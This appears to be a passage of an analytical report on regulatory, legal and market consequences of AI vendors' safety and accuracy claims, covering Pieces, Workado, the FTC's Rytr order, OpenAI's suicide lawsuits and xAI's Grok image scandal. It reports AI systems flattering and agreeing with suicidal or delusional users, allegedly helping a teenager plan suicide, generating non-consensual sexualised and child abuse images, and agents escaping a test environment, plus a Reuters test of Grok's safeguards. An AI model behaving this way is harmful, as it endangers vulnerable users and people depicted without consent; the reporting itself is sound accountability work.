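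The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, though all of them come from the same review. The company could report an even lower one by counting only the errors that remained after doctors had corrected the drafts. Sampling short, routine stays would probably also lower the figure, because their summaries are likely to contain fewer errors than those of patients with several illnesses. Tired reviewers lower it too, by missing errors.

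Even with a clear definition, a rate this low takes an enormous sample to support. If a fraction p of summaries contain a severe error, the chance of finding none in n independent summaries is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would have to check about 474,000 in total. A product with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would fail the 300,000-summary test 95% of the time, so a vendor has a good chance of passing only if its product's true error rate is well below the advertised rate.

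Pieces had enough summaries for such a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million, of which up to 54 could contain a severe error at the advertised rate. The obstacle is labour, because reviewing 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours and cost $2.5 million at $100 an hour.

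Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). At least four Texas hospitals used the software. If a court counted one violation per hospital, the maximum penalty for four hospitals would be $40,000, far less than the cost of the test. A court could instead count every advertisement, which would change the comparison.

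Texas did not seek a penalty in the settlement. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces agreed either to explain in its advertising how it defines its accuracy figures or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Publishing the definition would take little effort and would let a hospital see which of the possible rates Pieces is quoting. The agreement lasts five years, until 2029, unless Texas ends it early. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

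### Workado's 98%, and what the settlements share

Workado's claim would have been far easier to test. It advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC put the figure at 53%, according to Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025). Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI texts. A buyer could have found the problem in an afternoon by running the detector on 100 texts of known origin, because a detector that is right 98% of the time would almost never get 47 of them wrong. The final order, from August 2025, requires Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims.

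| Company | Claim | What the regulator said | Remedy besides limits on future claims | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Detects all weapons | Missed weapons in schools | Some schools could cancel | None |
| IntelliVision | Zero gender or racial bias | No adequate evidence | None | None |
| Pieces | Severe errors below 1 in 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate" | Explain the figures or hire an auditor | None |
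| Workado | 98% accurate | 53% accurate | Notify customers | None |

These orders do little to deter a first offence, because they mainly expose a vendor to civil penalties if it offends again. A vendor that expects only an order to stop can make an untested claim, keep the revenue and withdraw the claim when a regulator objects.

The Workado case followed the approach of Operation AI Comply, a campaign against deceptive uses of AI that the FTC launched in September 2024 with five cases. Three concerned schemes that promised income from online shops, one a "robot lawyer" that its seller had never tested against human lawyers, and one a writing tool called Rytr. In 2025, the FTC brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims, many of them made to other businesses (Fleischaker, 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*). In 2026, the FTC demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

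Some companies have had to pay over their claims about AI. AccessiBe, which said its AI could make websites meet accessibility guidelines, agreed to pay $1 million in 2025. The FTC won judgments of more than $20 million in its case against Click Profit, which had promised customers thousands of dollars a month from AI-run online shops. Lost money is easier to count than the harm from an inaccurate scanner, which may be one reason these companies had to pay and others did not.

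### The Rytr reversal

The FTC's case against Rytr was about what customers might do with its feature for writing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. A few words about a pair of shoes could produce a convincing story about wearing them on a long walk. Users could generate thousands of such reviews, misleading shoppers and taking sales from honest competitors. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on selling any service that generates reviews.

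The FTC set that order aside on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the FTC had reopened and cancelled a final order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades. The only two sitting commissioners, both Republicans, made the decision. One was Ferguson, by then the chairman, who had voted against the original order.

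The commissioners argued that almost every tool has both legal and illegal uses, so the possibility of fraud is not enough to make one unlawful. They said that banning tools for this reason would punish honest developers and deprive honest users of useful products. They also concluded that the original complaint did not describe a legal violation and that the order did not benefit consumers. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* takes the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

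The case for keeping the order is that Rytr's review feature was much narrower than a general writing tool. Invented details about a product are useful mainly to dishonest reviewers. Stopping one developer is also easier than finding thousands of anonymous reviewers. The ban covered only review writing, so Rytr could keep selling the rest of its product.

The FTC still pursues false claims about products, and Ferguson said in December 2025 that AI companies' claims were "not infrequently" found to be "wildly inaccurate", as DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) reports. But the policy gives developers a reason to say less about misuse. A developer risks a deception case if it advertises safeguards against fake reviews and they fail, but it now faces much less risk from the FTC if it has no safeguards and never mentions them.

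## OpenAI: claims that ChatGPT is safe for its users

OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, advertised safeguards that it later admitted could fail. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued the company. By October 2026 nine states and dozens of private plaintiffs had sued it too. The rulings reported by early December 2026 concerned procedure, not whether ChatGPT was safe. Investors raised OpenAI's valuation from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later.

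### What OpenAI claimed and what it admitted

OpenAI's safety claims range from vague to fairly specific. In a complaint filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General (2026) quotes the company's website as calling safety "core to our mission", and a LinkedIn post as saying that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI wrote about people in distress in a blog post on 26 August 2025, the day a teenager's parents sued the company: "Our top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse."

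"Core to our mission" is probably puffery, but "safe by default" is closer to a factual claim, because anyone could set up an account for a teenager with the default settings and see how ChatGPT responds to talk of self-harm. OpenAI can answer that it only promised to *help* keep teenagers safe, and a safeguard can help without always working.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, and admitted that the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. This sycophancy is especially dangerous when a user is suicidal or delusional, because the model may agree with them. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long conversations. Tests that use short conversations could therefore make ChatGPT look safer than it is for people in serious trouble,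 who may talk to it for hours.

ChatGPT has so many users that even rare failures affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in a thousand of them, that would still be 1,200 people a week.

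The evidence in Florida's complaint varies in quality. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and typically got a brief warning from ChatGPT followed by detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. This directly tested the claim about teenagers, although before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Other evidence concerns chatbots in general, such as a survey finding that 72% of teenagers have used AI for companionship, which is weak evidence about ChatGPT in particular.

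### From one family's lawsuit to dozens

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. They also allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards worked at first and weakened later.

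The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. It ordered OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The agency used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

On 6 November two legal groups filed seven more suits in California. The suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If OpenAI's documents confirm those warnings, the documents could matter more than any outside test, because they would show what the company knew when it made its safety claims.

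In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several smaller companies. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the attorneys general cited at least six deaths, complained of "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, and demanded stronger safeguards and testing. The letter imposed no penalty, but after receiving it the companies would find it harder to say they had not known about the danger.

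Some of the later suits concern people allegedly harmed by someone else's use of ChatGPT. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, as Fortune (2025) reported. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. In April 2026 families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits. They say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). These victims did not rely on OpenAI's advertising, so their strongest claims are about negligence or a defective product. Deception claims fit people who chose to use ChatGPT, or let their children use it, because they thought it was safe.

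The courts have moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in early February 2026 that a judge had grouped 12 of the California cases. The San Francisco Superior Court's order (2026) paused them until a trial judge took over. Matthew Raine opposed the grouping, perhaps because he had sued first and would have to wait for the others.

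The motion to group the cases described eight of them, five of which involved deaths. Two of the five people who died were under 18, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three were 23, 26 and 48, so protections for teenagers would not have covered them.

In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a separate suit by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated the Adams case, but Seeborg thought the two raised different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death. The California families were still pursuing their cases when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December.

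### What the states have to prove

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its complaint has ten counts, nine of which also name Altman. They fall into three groups:

| Basis | Counts | Main thing Florida has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Deceptive practices; fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI's claims or omissions misled people, or were likely to |
| Defective product | Design defect; failure to warn | ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, or lacked adequate warnings, and caused harm |
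| Other | Three for unfair or unconscionable practices, two for negligence, one for public nuisance | OpenAI treated users unfairly, was careless or endangered the public |

The deceptive-practices count is probably the easiest for Florida to prove. The test is close to the FTC's, and it does not require the state to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. Florida can then seek civil penalties if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The fraud count is harder because Florida also alleges that consumers relied on the claims and that minors were harmed as a result.

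In its design-defect count, Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have made it safer. OpenAI can answer the second argument by pointing to the many people who use ChatGPT without harm. It will find the third harder to answer if a simple change, such as ending a conversation about suicide, would have prevented deaths without making the product much less useful.

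Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued on 14 October 2026. They filed separately but used the same lawyers and much of the same text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The main charge is that OpenAI deceived people, especially parents, with unfounded safety claims. The states' examples include the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it chose for its app and its allegedly broken pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The complaints also cite AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment, and Iowa has a separate count about how the company tests its agents.

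In the eight suits, the states cite ChatGPT's design partly as evidence of deception. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The states also allege a public nuisance and want OpenAI to give up profits from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Their other claims vary with state law. Montana relies partly on a privacy statute, and Nebraska relies partly on a statute about designing online services for children.

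*Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. A judge in a consumer-protection case may be reluctant to regulate AI research in that way.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI says it has added protections for young people and will keep improving them. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that "no system is perfect" and that the company would work with the states on "realistic" AI policies, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). In court, OpenAI has made broader arguments, mostly about the claims of negligence and defective products.

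OpenAI's most far-reaching argument is that ChatGPT is not a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI used this argument in October 2026 against three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI also said it was not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. The plaintiffs amended their suits, and on 25 November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

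National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases. Strict product liability, which lets a victim recover for a dangerous defect without proving that the maker was careless, traditionally covers products but not services. If the court accepts that description, the families could lose their strict-liability claims but still sue for negligence.

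The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against the companion chatbot company Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. National Law Review interprets the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Both readings are understandable because the court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed. The case settled before the plaintiff had to prove them.

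AI developers may also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech and Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In June 2026 a California judge rejected both defences in a case that Meta and YouTube had lost over harm to a minor. The judge reasoned that the liability came from the platforms' design, not their content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Section 230 probably helps OpenAI less than Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. But the First Amendment could help OpenAI more, because a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words.

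These arguments do little to answer the deception claims, because OpenAI can have advertised ChatGPT falsely whether it is a product or a service. Its better replies are that its safety claims were puffery, or that it disclosed ChatGPT's limits. The chat window tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Florida says that OpenAI's advertisements left this out, and a general notice about mistakes may not lead a parent to expect that ChatGPT could help a child to self-harm.

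OpenAI's admission that safeguards weaken in long conversations could help either side. It shows candour, which makes intent to deceive less likely. However, the LinkedIn post about keeping teenagers safe was still online in June 2026, more than nine months after the admission. OpenAI would find it difficult to say it didn't know about the problem if it remained, though the post's claim might by then have been fair if the new controls had largely fixed it.

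### How much the cases could cost

The terms of Character.AI's settlements are not public, so they can't be used to estimate what a chatbot death costs. The $243 million Miami verdict against Tesla gives a rough high-end figure for one case. If OpenAI lost all 12 California cases grouped in February 2026 and paid that much in each, the total would be about $2.9 billion, or 0.3% of its $852 billion valuation. Most of the cases would probably cost far less, especially those that do not involve a death, but there are already dozens of other suits.

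The states' penalties are harder to estimate because the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful one. The complaint puts ChatGPT's users in the state in the millions, including tens of thousands under 13. The numbers below are illustrative:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty | Share of $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
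| Each advertisement | 20 | $200,000 | almost nothing |
| Each Florida user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million | 0.02% |
| Each Florida user | 2 million | $20 billion | 2.3% |

Florida is also seeking damages, and eight more states are seeking penalties. Insurance might cover some of the private suits, although insurers have begun to exclude losses caused by AI.

A court order could cost OpenAI more than the penalties if it required the company to verify every user's age or keep children off ChatGPT. It could also come sooner, because on 28 September 2026 Florida asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), which would restrict OpenAI before a trial.

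### Three valuations in a year

OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so their price becomes public only when it raises money or when employees and early backers sell shares to new investors in a secondary sale. Three such prices came out in the year to March 2026:

| Date | Legal event | OpenAI's growth |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | | Raises money at $300 billion |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | About 700 million weekly users |
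| September 2025 | FTC inquiry | |
| October 2025 | | Secondary sale at $500 billion; 800 million weekly users |
| November and December 2025 | Seven suits; letter from 42 attorneys general | |
| February and March 2026 | California groups 12 cases | Raises money at $852 billion; about 900 million weekly users |
| June 2026 | Florida sues; 42 attorneys general investigate | Files confidentially for a public offering |
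| October 2026 | Eight more states sue | Prepares to list its shares |

These prices are too far apart in time for an event study. A loss of 2.62%, the average for UK firms that had wronged customers or investors, would be about $22 billion for OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation. Nobody could detect a loss of that size in a company whose value had risen by $352 billion since the previous October.

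The October 2025 sale is more informative than the others because its price, a $500 billion valuation, was reported in early August, about three weeks before the Raines sued. Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at that valuation after the lawsuit and the start of the FTC's inquiry. The buyers evidently did not insist on a discount, although they might have paid more without the bad news.

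A private company's valuation can rise even when its investors are worried. Buyers of new shares often get the right to be paid before other shareholders if the company is sold. Buyers worried about the lawsuits could ask for stronger protection of this kind instead of a lower price, which would leave the published valuation unchanged.

Listed companies that own part of OpenAI don't provide a good test either. Microsoft held roughly 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so a $22 billion loss would have cost it about $6 billion. If Microsoft were worth $3 trillion, that would be 0.2% of its value, well within the ordinary daily movement of its share price.

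A public offering would make the suits matter more to investors. The Next Web (2026) reported that the investigation by 42 attorneys general became public days after OpenAI filed confidentially for its offering. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that analysts expected a valuation of up to $1 trillion and that OpenAI would have to disclose the legal risk in its filing. Any safety claims in the registration statement would also be subject to the stricter standard of Section 11.

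### Whether the lawsuits changed ChatGPT

The lawsuits may already have led OpenAI to change ChatGPT. It published its plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls the next month, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they used the service. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Several of these changes resemble what plaintiffs and attorneys general had asked for.

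But OpenAI also had other reasons to act. Press coverage and a Senate hearing put pressure on it in the same weeks as the first lawsuit, and it may have started work on parental controls earlier. In April 2025, months before the Raines sued, it withdrew the sycophantic update in response to user complaints. Users can easily notice flattery and object to it, but they are much less likely to notice a safeguard that fails in someone else's long conversation, so a lawsuit adds the most pressure there. The legal threat probably made OpenAI act sooner, even if it would eventually have added some of these protections anyway.

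The changes may be less protective than they sound. Florida alleges that the parental controls work only if a family links its accounts, and that parents get alerts only in "limited situations" and cannot ask to see what their child has told ChatGPT. A child whose parents don't know about the account gets no benefit from the controls. The eight states argue that adding safeguards does not prove that ChatGPT is now safe enough.

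Plaintiffs may also cite new safeguards as proof that a safer design was possible all along. Courts often limit this use of later safety improvements, because companies might otherwise put off making them. OpenAI also has to describe each safeguard accurately. If it tells parents that they will get an alert when their child is in danger, some will check on the child less often and will be worse off if the alert doesn't come.

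## xAI: Grok's sexualised images and the fixes that were announced

On 14 January 2026 the social network X said it had stopped its chatbot, Grok, from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. That day and over the next two weeks, Reuters journalists asked Grok for sexualised images of themselves and one another, and it produced them in 74 of 98 attempts. Regulators on three continents had begun to act within days of the first reports of such images, but by early December none of the main investigations had ended in a fine or settlement. In June, Grok's owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion in what was then the largest initial share sale ever, though Anthropic's has since surpassed it.

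### What X announced

xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, has owned X since March 2025. It added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content that summer, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. In December it gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit described in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). People used them to undress women and children in photos. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

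X first limited the image tools on its own site to paying subscribers on 9 January, while the separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The statement of 14 January, quoted by Channels TV (2026), had three parts:

- Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers.
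- X would stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images are illegal.
- Only subscribers could create or edit images through Grok's account on X.

The promise about editing photos was narrower than it looked. DW quotes X as saying it had acted to "prevent the Grok account from allowing the editing of images of real people" in such clothes. People tag that account in public posts, but Gizmodo pointed out that different rules applied to someone who opened the Grok tab on X instead. A careful reader could work this out, but many people probably understood the promise to mean that Grok would stop undressing anyone. Under the FTC's test for deception, X would be responsible for that broader reading if it was reasonable.

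### Testing the fix

Unlike most safety claims, this one was easy to check. Reporters used a free account on the Grok app to make revealing images of a person on the evening of the announcement, according to an article reposted as techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*. Musk blamed such problems on users' requests and on "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts.

Reuters ran a larger test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often told Grok that the person had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

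| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. Across the whole test, Grok replied only seven times that a request was inappropriate. At other times it failed to comply in other ways, for example by returning an error message or a picture of a different person.

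Reuters could not tell whether the model, the policy or luck was responsible for the lower rate in late January. xAI may still have been improving the safeguards, but if nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Some of the first prompts may also have been sent before X's evening announcement. The second batch was sent after it, and two-thirds of those requests still worked.

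The test is strong evidence against the broad reading of X's promise and much weaker evidence against the narrow one. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in such large numbers, so X had apparently fixed the publicly visible part of the problem. Desmarais reported on a think tank's analysis in which most Grok content from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That finding is little help in judging whether X kept its promise, because X had not said it would stop Grok from making explicit pictures of invented adults.

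Reuters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. Because three competitors had already solved this problem, xAI has a weaker claim that the technology is hard and unpredictable, a defence that helped Tesla against its investors.

### Quick investigations without results

The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, demanded explanations from X on 5 January (UNN, *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*). French ministers had already complained to prosecutors, and India's government wanted answers too. Within days, the Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*).

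Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines went further and temporarily blocked Grok. Like the suspension of Cruise's permits, a block stops the service before anyone has proved a case. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its fix. It is unclear whether their regulators tested Grok first, and neither replied to Reuters. A safety claim that was at best partly true may therefore have been enough to end the quickest penalty X faced.

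The main investigations had moved much more slowly by early December:

| Authority | First formal step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Investigation, 12 January | Open, with no provisional finding |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, 14 January; demand to stop, 16 January | No result announced |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | Undecided |
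| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November | Just begun |

Thirty-five state attorneys general also wrote to xAI on 23 January, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Britain's Information Commissioner opened an investigation, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes, and Ireland's data regulator followed in February. Three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action in March. Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026) noted that California had said nothing new about its investigation since January.

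Part of the delay is procedural, because Ofcom must issue provisional findings and let X respond before it can make a final decision. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), in October the regulator dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography to move faster on illegal images. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted material, and X had corrected this when told.

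Ofcom can investigate what happens on X but not the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user in private, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X's fix was similarly strictest for the public account, which regulators could most easily see and reach.

The Commission has to decide whether Grok counts as part of X. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of the three risk assessment reports X had filed assessed Grok. In one report, X also made a safety claim to the regulator, classing the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and describing the controls as managed. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a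 related system.

According to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, the outcry over Grok prompted the EU to ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if the Commission does not enforce existing ones.

### The states' case against the January statements

Virginia's lawsuit alleges that X's January statements announcing the fix were themselves an offence, "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make the images through the Grok app and website. It also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly swapped prompts for getting round the limits, and that charging for the image tools simply made the abuse profitable.

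Virginia can cite xAI's published instructions to Grok, which Rankin reports allegedly told it to "assume good intent" and said that words like "girl" do not necessarily mean a child. The state argues that xAI deliberately kept its safeguards weak to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that such images have no place on X or in Grok, and that it acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also says it acts against users' accounts and notifies the police.

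Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus any profits from the conduct. If a court counted each of the 23,000 images in Vergnolle's figure as a violation, the penalty would be $57.5 million. That assumption favours the state, since most of those images probably had nothing to do with Virginia, but the penalty would still be only about 0.003% of SpaceX's value at its share sale.

### Three rounds of money

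xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, the day after the Commission and Ofcom demanded explanations. The timing looks striking but proves little, because investors in a round that size would normally have agreed terms before the outcry began.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February, a week after the Commission opened its investigation. The deal lifted SpaceX's private valuation above $1 trillion, according to Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two companies as "under common control". Because Musk was in charge of both, the price is weaker evidence of what outside investors thought of xAI than a price agreed between unrelated companies would be.

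The June share sale is a better test. SpaceX priced its shares at $135 on 11 June, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). SpaceX had warned buyers in its prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also disclosed the investigations and class actions, and said that it could lose access to some markets, as had already happened. These disclosures also protect SpaceX, because investors who later sue over the prospectus will find it hard to argue that it hid the risk.

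| Date | Share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $135.00 | Price set for the sale |
| 12 June | $160.95 | First day's close |
| Later in June | $225.64 | Highest price |
| 16 July | Below $135 | First close under the sale price |
| 4 December | about $131.55 | Doubts about a merger with Tesla |

The shares had fallen as low as $104.83, according to finanzen.at's *If You'd Invested $10,000 in SpaceX at Its IPO* (2026). None of these moves has an obvious link to Grok's images. *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026) attributes the fall on 4 December to the Tesla merger, a general sell-off in AI shares, and the approaching date when early shareholders could sell. The price had also dropped below $135 on 20 November, three days before Virginia and Oregon sued. On the day of the lawsuits, SpaceX shares rose, as did the wider market, and the investment bank Jefferies published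 its first rating of the company, a "buy".

### Small fines or a small product

One explanation for investors' calm is that they expected fines to be small. The maximum fines are known, although it is less clear whether regulators would base them on the revenue of X and xAI or of all SpaceX. Using 2025 figures from Wired and Fortune (2026):

| | X and xAI only | All of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $3.2 billion | $18.7 billion |
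| UK maximum (10%) | $320 million | $1.87 billion |
| EU maximum (6%) | $192 million | $1.12 billion |
| Both, as a share of $1.77 trillion | 0.03% | 0.17% |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty. The Commission has fined X only once under the Digital Services Act, for €120 million in December 2025, before it investigated the images, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for all its potential legal losses, including those from complaints about Grok.

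The other explanation is that Grok was a small part of what investors were buying. It had 1.9 million paying subscribers in March 2026. At the basic US price of $10 a month, they would bring in about $230 million a year, or 1.2% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The satellite internet service Starlink brought in more than two-thirds of revenue when SpaceX filed its prospectus, while the AI division lost $6.3 billion in 2025. The AI division has since come to account for $7.6 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue, but largely by renting out computing power to customers who have little reason to care what images Grok produces.

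The second explanation probably accounts for more of the June sale. Even if regulators had banned Grok everywhere, SpaceX would have lost little current revenue, so investors had little need to estimate the fines. They may have valued Grok's potential, but that depended more on whether xAI could build competitive models. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that an investor group that criticised the prospectus asked about staff departures and whether xAI's assets had lost value.

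This explanation works less well for the January round, whose investors were investing in xAI alone. They may have expected small fines or not foreseen the scandal. They also had little reason to fear that xAI would lose customers, since most of the people harmed were outsiders. The older studies of corporate misconduct found that harming outsiders does little damage to a firm's reputation.

Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX blamed an overhaul of its advertising tools, though some advertisers may have left because of the images. Subscription revenue from Grok and X rose by $177 million, but it had been growing before the scandal, so the rise does not prove that the images or the new paywall attracted subscribers. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites.

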